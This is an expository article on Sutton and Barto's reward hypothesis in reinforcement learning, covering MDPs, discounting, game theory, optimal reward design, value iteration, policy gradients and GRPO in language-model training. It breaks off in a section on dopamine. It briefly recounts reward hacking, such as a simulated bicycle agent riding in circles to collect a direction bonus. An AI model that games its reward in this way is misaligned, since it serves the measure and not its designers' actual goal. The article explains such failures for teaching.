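# The scalar reward premise in reinforcement learning and its limits when several agents learn together

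## Background: agents, rewards, returns and games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Everything it acts upon is its environment. After each action the agent receives a number from the environment, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Supervised learning, the more familiar method, uses examples that come with the correct answer attached. A reinforcement learning agent is not shown the right action, and it cannot tell from a reward of 2 whether another action would have brought 5. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward cannot serve as a correct answer because an action that brings little reward now may lead to a situation from which the agent can collect far more later.

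### States, actions and rewards

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide time into steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and uses it to choose an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state, and the loop repeats. A state can be a long list of sensor readings, and an action can be a set of voltages for a robot arm's motors, but the reward is always a single number.

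An agent's environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even parts of the same machine. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment. The calculation of the reward does too, even if a circuit inside the robot performs it and the agent knows exactly how it works. Sutton and Barto treat this calculation as something the agent cannot alter because the reward defines the task.

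The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The condition also applies to rewards, so an agent cannot earn a bonus for something it did ten steps ago unless the state records it.

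Sutton and Barto's example of a small MDP is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The MDP has two states, high charge and low charge. In either state the robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring it one, and when the charge is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols, and the table uses illustrative numbers for them.

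| Charge | Action | Result | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Charge stays high | 0.7 | 2 |
| High | Search | Charge falls to low | 0.3 | 2 |
| High | Wait | Charge stays high | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Charge stays low | 0.6 | 2 |
| Low | Search | Battery runs flat, rescue, charge back to high | 0.4 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Charge stays low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Charge back to high | 1 | 0 |

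The charge level is a good enough state here because nothing else affects what happens next. If the battery wore out with use and drained faster after a few hundred searches, the charge level alone would no longer satisfy the Markov condition, and the designer would have to add the number of past searches to the state.

### Return and discount factor

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. For a task with a natural end, such as a board game, a plain sum will do. The can-collecting robot has no such end, and a plain sum then breaks down: a robot that earned 1 at every step for ever would have an infinite return, and so would one that earned 2, and the sum could not tell them apart. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay:

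G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here G is the return, R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The sum is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Take a run of four steps that starts with a high charge. The robot searches and finds three cans. It searches again, finds one can, and the charge drops to low. It searches a third time and the battery runs flat. After the rescue it waits, and someone brings it a can. The rewards are 3, 1, −3 and 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is

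3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−3) + 0.729 × 1 = 3 + 0.9 − 2.43 + 0.729 = 2.199.

If the robot had gone back to recharge at the third step, the rewards would have been 3, 1, 0 and 1, and the return would have been 4.629. The rescue lowers the return by 2.43 rather than 3 because it comes two steps after the first reward, so its penalty is discounted twice.

The discount factor can also be read as a probability of survival. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, later rewards are less likely to arrive, and multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay gives its expected value. At γ = 0.9, the robot would work for ten steps on average. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also notes that discounting encourages an agent to finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so an agent that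 maximises its return prefers the shorter route.

The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. On a low charge, waiting then earns 1, recharging earns 0, and searching averages 0 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3). A robot that maximised this return would search until its charge fell and then wait for cans indefinitely, because recharging brings no immediate reward. Albrecht and colleagues therefore treat the discount factor as part of the problem statement. Strictly speaking, an engineer who adjusts it to speed up learning also changes the agent's goal.

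### Policies and value functions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between searching and waiting". How many cans turn up and when the battery fails depend on chance, so no policy guarantees a particular return. The agent therefore tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

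The value function of a policy gives this expected return for each starting state. For the policy of searching on a high charge and recharging on a low one, two equations determine it:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 × v(high) + 0.3 × v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

Each equation sets the value of a state equal to the average reward of the next step plus the discounted average value of the robot's next state. Solving the two equations gives a value of 15.7 when the charge is high and 14.2 when it is low. Policies can be compared by repeating the calculation for each one.

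| Policy | Value at high charge | Value at low charge |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always search | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| Search when high, wait when low | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 15.7 | 14.2 |

The last policy is the best in both states, and no policy outside the table beats it. Sutton and Barto state that a finite MDP always has at least one policy, called an optimal policy, that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. With one agent, "maximise the expected return" therefore sets a definite standard of success, even when the agent cannot compute an optimal policy exactly.

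The value of an action in a given state, often called a Q-value, is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. When the charge is low and the agent follows the best policy afterwards, recharging is worth 14.2, waiting 13.8 and searching 13.3. An agent that knows these three numbers can choose the best action without looking further ahead, because they already include the expected later rewards. It does not need the table of probabilities either. It can estimate Q-values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each action in each state.

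The optimal policy depends on the reward of −3 for a rescue, which expresses the designer's judgement that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good. If a rescue carried no penalty, searching on a low charge would become the best choice, and the battery would run flat in four out of ten such searches.

### Two agents and a payoff table

In the office, the probabilities stay the same whatever the robot learns. That changes when there is a second agent that has its own rewards and whose actions affect the first agent's rewards. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, calls agents "players", policies "strategies" and rewards "payoffs". Its simplest model is a game in which all players simultaneously choose one action each, and each then receives a reward that depends on everyone's actions.

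The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the usual credit for its discovery goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and tried the game out on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both receive a token sentence. Staying silent is the cooperative move, since it helps the partner; confessing is defection. With rewards in place of sentences, so that higher is better, a common choice of numbers is this, with the first agent's reward first in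 each cell:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best policy for one agent could depend on what the others do, so game theorists begin with the best response, a policy that maximises one agent's expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. In a single play, the return is the one reward. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response in both cases.

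Defection is still better if the second agent chooses at random, cooperating with probability *p*. Cooperation then brings the first agent 3*p* on average, and defection brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defection is ahead by 1 + *p*, which is at least 1 for any *p*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs, not what the other wants or how well the other reasons.

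A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In the table, defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting for certain therefore also earns more than any random mixture of the two actions, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single play. It gives each agent 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

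John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, though in some games the players must randomise to reach it. An equilibrium may be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a game may have more than one. Flood and Dresher doubted that equilibria were the natural solutions of games and regarded their dilemma as a counterexample.

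### Two questions

The robot and prisoner examples both specified the rewards in advance. The reward hypothesis, in Sutton and Barto's book, is the claim that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a received scalar (single-number) signal. This seems reasonable for the robot once someone has decided how to weigh a rescue against collected cans, but it is less obvious that every goal allows such a decision. The prisoners each maximised a clearly defined reward, yet reached an outcome worse for both than another available one. The same difficulty can arise in a Markov game, the many-agent version of an MDP, in which the agents' actions together change the state and each agent receives its own reward.

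Can a goal be written as one number per step? If several learners each receive such a number, does that determine what they will do?

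## What Sutton and Barto claim

Sutton and Barto hypothesize, without claiming to prove it, that one number per step can express any goal. They write that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...".

The wording is older than the 2018 edition of the book. Sutton put an almost identical version on a web page in 2004, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a University of Michigan doctoral thesis, quotes it. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, David Abel and Michael Herrmann also cite a 2017 statement of the hypothesis by Michael Littman. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal conditions under which the hypothesis holds, and Bowling and colleagues credit the sentence to Sutton and Littman together in their conference slides. The idea is now so standard that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*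 (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three.

### The wording

The hypothesis is about all "goals and purposes", which include much more than the tasks that engineers give to machines. One clear counterexample would therefore refute it.

By "well thought of", Sutton and Barto claim only that a number is a good way to describe a goal, not that a goal is a number. They do not define "good", and in practice they judge by usefulness. Some such standard is necessary because a description alone is easy to produce. For any policy that names one action for each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes the policy optimal, however foolish it is. But a designer who could write down that reward would already know which action to take in every state, and the agent would have nothing left to learn. Sutton and Barto count it as a major advantage of reinforcement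 learning that a reward normally requires no such knowledge.

"Expected value" means that only the average counts, so a certain return of 10 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 20. Designers have not always accepted this. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had to bet on some squares before it saw the clue. For each possible bet, it estimated the probability that it would win the game. According to Sutton and Barto, the IBM team found that always choosing the bet with the highest estimate involved "a frightening amount of risk". The team therefore penalized riskier bets and ruled out those that would leave Watson too badly placed after a wrong answer, which slightly lowered its chance of winning. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the team also wanted something besides victory, perhaps to avoid an embarrassing collapse on television,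 and that another reward would have captured both aims. That may be true, but the hypothesis is hard to test on single cases if a supporter can usually propose another reward.

"Cumulative sum" means that rewards add up over time, so small choices by the designer can have large effects. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot should get out of a maze quickly, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, escaping after 20 steps and escaping after 2,000 both bring a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape fixes this, because the returns become −20 and −2,000. But if the designer then added 2 to each of those rewards, the robot would receive 1 for every step it stayed inside and would maximize its return by never leaving. In a discounted task that goes on forever,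 adding a constant *c* to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it raises every return by the same amount, *c*/(1 − γ).

Because the signal is "scalar", a designer who cares about two things has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty at each step for jerky movement. The size of the penalty determines how much jerkiness one more object is worth. "Received" means that the agent gets the number from its environment.

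### The case for the hypothesis

Sutton and Barto concede that stating goals as rewards might at first seem limiting, but they respond with examples of how it has been used. Researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion. The designer of the can-collecting robot could also give it a negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. For chess, the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

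One of the book's case studies is a learning controller for a computer's main memory, designed by Engin İpek and colleagues in 2008. The controller decides the order in which to carry out requests to read and write data, and it often has to open the right row of memory cells first. The agent earned 1 for each read or write and 0 for everything else, including opening rows. It still learned to open rows, because this made later rewards possible. In simulations, nine demanding applications ran between 7% and 33% faster than with the best conventional controller, and 19% faster on average. The engineers enforced the hardware's strict timing rules outside the reward, by removing any command that would break them from the agent's options. A large penalty might have expressed the same requirement, but the agent could then have broken the rules while it was still learning.

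Examples like these support the claim that many goals can be expressed as a scalar reward, but they cannot establish that all goals can. Most of the examples have an outcome that is easy to count, such as metres walked, cans collected or games won.

The examples also illustrate the rule that designers should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto would reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. Sorg recounts a real case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap, until they also penalised travel in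 the wrong direction.

Following this rule can make learning slow, because an agent rewarded only for final success may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. In their chapter on open problems, Sutton and Barto recommend leaving the reward unchanged and giving the agent a better start, such as an initial guess at the value function, which experience then corrects. Another remedy is shaping, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner used to train animals. The trainer first rewards easy approximations, then moves step by step towards the real task. If an expert can already do the task, an algorithm can try to infer a reward from the expert's behaviour. It cannot recover the expert's reward exactly, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward that is the same for every state and action makes all behaviour optimal.

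Sutton and Barto write that designers often find a reward by trial and error, trying one, watching what the agent learns, and adjusting the reward if they dislike the result. To do this, a designer must have some standard for good behaviour before any reward expresses it. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since a suitable reward may still exist, but finding it can be most of the designer's work. Sutton and Barto mention a household robot as a case where the designer's goal is hard to translate into a reward.

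### Why the reward lies outside the agent

Sutton and Barto count the reward calculation as part of the environment because if the can-collecting robot could set its own reward, it could choose a high number and ignore the cans. Knowing how the reward is calculated would not let it skip the work, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

An animal's reward signals likewise come from outside the part of it that learns. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues divide the environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, which includes its muscles and the brain systems that produce all its reward signals. Food is in the external part, but how rewarding it is depends on whether the animal is hungry. Sorg points out that a machine rarely has anyone in the world to give it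 the right rewards, so its designer also has to build the component that produces them.

Sutton and Barto propose that three signals between agent and environment (actions, states and rewards) suffice for any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour. They then qualify this, saying that the framework "may not be sufficient to represent all decision-learning problems usefully". In Exercise 3.2 they ask whether MDPs can usefully represent all goal-directed learning tasks and whether there are any clear exceptions. Doubts about the framework are compatible with the reward hypothesis, which concerns only the reward. One number might express a task's goal perfectly well even if the task fits the framework badly, for example because the agent cannot observe the full state.

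### Claims that resemble the hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. This is a claim about what a learner will become able to do, so someone could accept that every goal can be expressed as a reward and still doubt that maximising one would produce language or general knowledge.

The hypothesis also does not imply that people live for pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training to reach a goal. Psychologists disagree about what rewards an animal. Singh and colleagues describe one theory in which animals are rewarded by the reduction of bodily needs such as hunger, and another in which they are rewarded by pleasant feelings. They also cite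 experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and others in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach new spaces. Reinforcement learning does not depend on which theory is right, because its mathematics is the same wherever the reward number comes from.

It also doesn't follow that a trained agent wants reward, though Sutton and Barto's language can suggest this, as when they write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". Training changes a policy, and the finished policy need not refer to reward. The can-collecting robot's best policy is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low. If an engineer stopped the learning and disconnected the reward calculation, the robot would behave the same way. Other agents do use a reward function when they act. The planning agents in Sorg's thesis, for example, add up the rewards of possible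 futures before each move. Whether an agent uses reward to make decisions therefore depends on its design.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg showed that the designer's own measure of success is not always the best reward to give an agent. The idea began with evolution. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto noted that the usual theory leaves the source of rewards unspecified, and they looked for it in the pressure on animals to survive and reproduce. An animal's evolutionary success depends on how many offspring it has in its lifetime, but the animal cannot observe that number and learn from it, so it learns from tastes, pains and curiosity instead.

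Sorg applies the same separation to a human designer. The designer has one reward function for scoring the agent's behaviour and may give the agent a different one to learn from. The optimal reward problem is to find the function that leads to the best score:

R* = arg max E[U(h)], where h is the history that agent G(R) produces in environment M.

Here R is a candidate reward function, G(R) is the agent when it uses that function, and h is the history of everything the agent observes and does. U(h) is the designer's return for that history, and E is the expected value. The designer runs the agent with each candidate, scores the resulting history with U, and keeps the candidate with the highest average score. If the designer's own reward function is among the candidates, the chosen one cannot have a lower expected score.

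In one of Sorg's experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at random at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm eaten. The bird plans ahead without limit, but it cannot see a worm until it reaches the same cell, and it does not remember which corridors it has checked.

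Sorg searched for a better reward by combining one for eating with one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating the action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after 50 steps earns 0.98. The best combination Sorg found weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. The results are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, and the last column converts them into worms per run.

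| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited bird, designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Limited bird, best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that keeps track of checked corridors | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than chance. It kept returning to the same place because it could not perceive that it had just looked there. The novelty reward led it to try other corridors. The bird that sought novelty did thousands of times better by the designer's count of worms, even though the designer did not value novelty.

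The gain depends on the agent's limitations. In another version, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no other reward beat the designer's.

The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In a different grid, the designer valued a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning this took about 12,000 steps. When the agent had only 12,000 to 25,000 steps in total, the best reward encouraged eating worms and penalised eating fish, because too little time remained after learning to fish for the agent to do better than by eating worms. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait on the way to the pond.

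In all these cases both the designer's measure and the agent's reward are scalar, so the results do not contradict the hypothesis. They do challenge the rule that a reward should not specify how to reach the goal. Sorg suggests that a chess program might benefit from a reward for taking the opponent's queen, which is close to the example that Sutton and Barto warn against. But Sorg's designer tests each reward by the games the program wins with it, and would reject one that led the program to take queens and lose. Such testing takes a lot of computation. These two experiments searched for rewards by running the agent repeatedly in very small worlds, and the best reward for one agent may not suit another. Sutton and Barto accept the main result in their discussion of reward design, where they write that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's.

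### Sutton's later statements

Sutton returned to the hypothesis in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, and said it had taken many years to become comfortable with the idea of a single number. Sutton observed that people seem to have many goals, such as money, a nice car, a good home and good relationships, but cannot have everything and must choose. Sutton argued that these goals are really competing strategies for getting one thing, reward. Sutton's evidence is that people are good at such trade-offs, even between things that seem impossible to compare, like home life and work.

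People do choose between home and work, but this does not show that one scale lies behind all their decisions, because they might choose differently on another day or when a third option is available.

Hanson also objected that laboratory animals that had learned to press a lever for food kept pressing it after researchers put free food in the cage, as if the work itself mattered to them. Sutton granted that people value understanding the world apart from benefits such as food and drink. He answered "Maybe, but maybe not" to whether reward therefore needs more than one dimension, and called the single number a "null hypothesis" to keep for as long as possible. This is more cautious than the textbook's word "all" suggests. When Hanson argued that reward could not be enough without a model of the world, Sutton replied that reward specifies the problem and that a model belongs to the solution.

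Sutton also used the conversation to distinguish reward from feeling good. A researcher who hears that a grant has come through feels good because her prediction of future reward has risen, although no reward has arrived yet. Sutton identified the brain chemical dopamine with that change in prediction, not with reward itself.

In the 2023 discussion, Sutton and Haas agreed that the hypothesis helps to explain moral thinking but disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain. Taha reports that they see motivations as involuntary, so someone who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. This fits with placing reward outside the agent, since a person can choose whether to eat the pizza but not whether to enjoy it. They also discussed a "rational intelligence" that might set goals that serve a longer-term purpose without maximising immediate reward. The hypothesis already allows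 for this, because the agent maximises the sum of reward over time, which a sacrifice now can increase. A goal would be an exception if it lowered a person's expected total reward even in the long run.

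## Why the methods need a single number

The can-collecting robot could receive two numbers at each step instead of one, a count of cans and a count of rescues. Suppose one policy collects 20 cans a day and needs one rescue, and another collects 16 cans and needs none. The two counts alone do not determine which policy the robot should learn. The first policy is better if a rescue counts as a loss of three cans (17 to 16), but the second is better if it counts as a loss of five (16 to 15).

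To pick a best option, an agent needs a complete ordering, in which any two options are either equal or one is better. Single numbers always have such an ordering, but pairs of numbers don't if "better" means better on both counts. A designer could order the pairs strictly, for instance by putting fewer rescues first and using cans only to break ties. But then the smallest difference in expected rescues would outweigh any number of cans, and a tiny error in the robot's estimates could reverse its choice. A single number is therefore the convenient way to get a complete ordering, though not the only one.

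Even with a scalar reward, some policies are hard to rank. Always searching does better than always waiting when the battery starts with a high charge, but slightly worse when it starts with a low one. Sutton and Barto call one policy better than another only if it does at least as well from every state, so neither of these policies is better than the other. The standard methods avoid this problem by comparing actions in one state at a time.

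### The Bellman optimality equation

The central equation of the field, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, starts from a simple property of the return. The return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step onwards:

G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …) = R₁ + γG′

Averaging over chance gives the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* for an agent that behaves as well as possible afterwards:

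q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the average next reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and v\*(s′) is the highest expected return available from there. The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent that behaves optimally takes the action with the largest q\*, so the value of a state is the value of its best action:

v\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′) ]

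This is the Bellman optimality equation. For the robot it becomes two equations, one for each state:

v\*(high) = max { 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 v\*(high) + 0.3 v\*(low)], 1 + 0.9 v\*(high) }

v\*(low) = max { 0.9 × [0.6 v\*(low) + 0.4 v\*(high)], 1 + 0.9 v\*(low), 0.9 v\*(high) }

The entries for a high charge stand for searching and waiting, and those for a low charge stand for searching, waiting and recharging. The equations for a fixed policy had one expression per state because the policy already specified the action. Here the action is the one with the largest entry, so each entry must be a single number. If each were a pair of values, one for cans and one for rescues, there might be no largest entry.

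### Three rounds of value iteration

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equations, so value iteration starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. The table starts from 0 for both states.

| Round | High: search | High: wait | New value, high | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge | New value, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
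| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | **1.00** |
| 2 | 3.53 | 2.80 | **3.53** | 1.26 | 1.90 | 1.80 | **1.90** |
| 3 | 4.74 | 4.18 | **4.74** | 2.30 | 2.71 | 3.18 | **3.18** |

In the second round, for example, searching on a high charge is worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.53. On a low charge, waiting looks best in the first two rounds because recharging earns no immediate reward. By the third round, the value of a high charge has grown enough to make recharging better than waiting. The robot now has its best policy, although the values are still far below their final levels of 15.7 for a high charge and 14.2 for a low one.

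The guesses are certain to converge to those levels because the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most *d* in any state. For a given action, both updates add the same average reward to γ times a weighted average of next-state values, so the results differ by at most γ*d*. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen this gap, because if every entry in a list changes by at most γ*d*, the largest value also changes by at most γ*d*.

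So the equation has only one solution. If there were two different solutions, the update would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Banach's theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Murphy notes that each round of value iteration therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. In the example, that error falls from 15.7 to 13.7, 12.3 and then 11.0, and it drops below 0.01 within 70 rounds.

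The calculation also assumes that the robot can choose its best action in one state without reconsidering its choices elsewhere, since the values of the next states already account for them. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this assumption fails once several agents have their own rewards, because each agent's best action then depends on the other agents' policies.

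### Why acting greedily improves a policy

A second method starts from a policy instead of a guess about values. It computes the policy's value function, then changes the policy to choose, in each state, the action that would be best if the old policy were followed afterwards. This is called acting greedily with respect to the value function.

If the robot searches on a high charge and waits on a low one, its expected return is 12.7 from a high charge and 10.0 from a low one. If it recharged once on a low charge and then returned to this policy, its expected return would be 0.9 × 12.7 = 11.4, which is better than 10.0. Since recharging once is an improvement, recharging every time is a larger one, and it raises the value on a low charge to 14.2.

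The general proof repeats this step. Replacing the first action with the greedy one cannot lower the expected return from any state. The same is then true of the second action, the third, and so on, until the agent follows the new policy throughout. When no switch brings an improvement, the policy's values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. The robot has only six deterministic policies, so the process must stop. Starting from "always wait", the robot first switches to searching when its charge is high, then to recharging when its charge is low, after which no switch improves the policy.

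### One number in every update

Both methods require the transition probabilities and must go through every state. Sutton and Barto put the number of states in backgammon at about 10²⁰. At a million states a second, one round of value iteration would take about three million years. Practical methods therefore learn from the states an agent visits, and they use the scalar as a multiplier.

Temporal-difference learning, one of the most widely used of these methods, compares two successive predictions. Suppose an agent leaves state S, receives reward R and arrives in S′, and let V stand for its current estimates. The temporal-difference error is

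δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

and the agent changes its estimate for S by a small fraction of δ. A positive error means that things turned out better than it had predicted.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work, in which the quantity to predict is the remaining time in minutes. On leaving the office, the driver expects a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining and the driver expects another 35. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, so the driver can raise the first estimate without waiting to get home. The later errors are −5 minutes after a clear highway, +5 after a delay behind a slow truck, and +3 after the last stretch behind it. The errors add up to 13 minutes, the difference between the actual journey of 43 minutes and the original prediction of 30.

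When a neural network stores the estimates, the update changes all its adjustable numbers, or parameters, together. Calculus gives the direction each parameter must move to raise the estimate. A single number, δ, sets how far they all move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the classic version, REINFORCE, the agent acts until the task ends and then changes its parameters θ for each action A that it took in a state S:

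θ ← θ + α(G − b) ∇ ln π(A | S)

The last factor is the direction that most increases the probability of taking that action again. G is the return that followed, α is a small step size, and *b* is a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value. Without a baseline, an agent whose returns all lay between 90 and 110 would raise the probability of every action it tried, and would come to favor the better actions only because their increases were slightly larger. With a baseline of 100, a return of 105 makes an action more likely and a return of 95 makes it less likely. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and its effects on the different actions cancel out. But it can make the updates much less erratic and learning much faster. Actor–critic methods replace G − b with the temporal-difference error.

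Suppose the robot had separate returns for cans and rescues, and an action increased one but decreased the other. The first return would make the action more likely and the second would make it less likely. The parameters can only move one way at a time, so something has to combine the two updates. The robot could still learn to predict both returns without weighing one against the other, because each prediction would have its own temporal-difference error.

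### From a marked answer to an advantage

In language model training, a single number may have to replace a lot of information. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In Murphy's description of the reinforcement learning problem, the state is the user's prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is 0 until the answer is complete. The whole answer then receives one score.

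For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, with 1 for the right result or for code that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. For tasks such as summaries or poems, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

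where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of such comparisons. Another language model can also act as the judge, sometimes with written principles to apply.

A rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, needs the same reduction to one score. Suppose, for illustration, that a rubric gives 0.6 for a correct result, 0.3 for a clear explanation and 0.1 for keeping to the requested length. The model writes four answers to the same prompt:

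| Answer | Correct | Clear | Right length | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | +0.59 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| D | No | No | No | 0.0 | −1.47 |

The last column follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score (0.5 here) from the answer's score, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (0.34 here). Because the group average is the baseline, the developers don't have to train a second large network to estimate values.

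GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens. The update for answer C therefore makes its clear explanation less likely along with its mistake, and only comparisons across many other answers can separate the two. Murphy calls the method statistically inefficient for this reason. If the rubric gave 0.3 for correctness and 0.6 for clarity, B and C would swap scores, and training would encourage the clear wrong answer and discourage the unclear right one.

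If all four answers had the same score, there would be no differences to learn from. If seven out of eight answers pass a check, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the one failure an advantage of −2.65. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division, so the failure gets −0.875. Developers often also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour, which adds another aim to the same number.

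Some methods never compute an explicit score. Direct Preference Optimization, for example, trains the model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Its derivation still assumes that one number ranks the answers. It starts with a scalar reward and then expresses that reward in terms of how much more likely the trained model is than the original model to give an answer.

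### The evidence from dopamine

In the 1990s, neuroscientists unexpectedly found that the activity of dopamine neurons resembled temporal-difference errors. They had long suspected that dopamine signals reward, partly because James Olds and Peter Milner had found in 1954 that rats would keep pressing a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. Sutton and Barto recount how experiments in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory changed this view.

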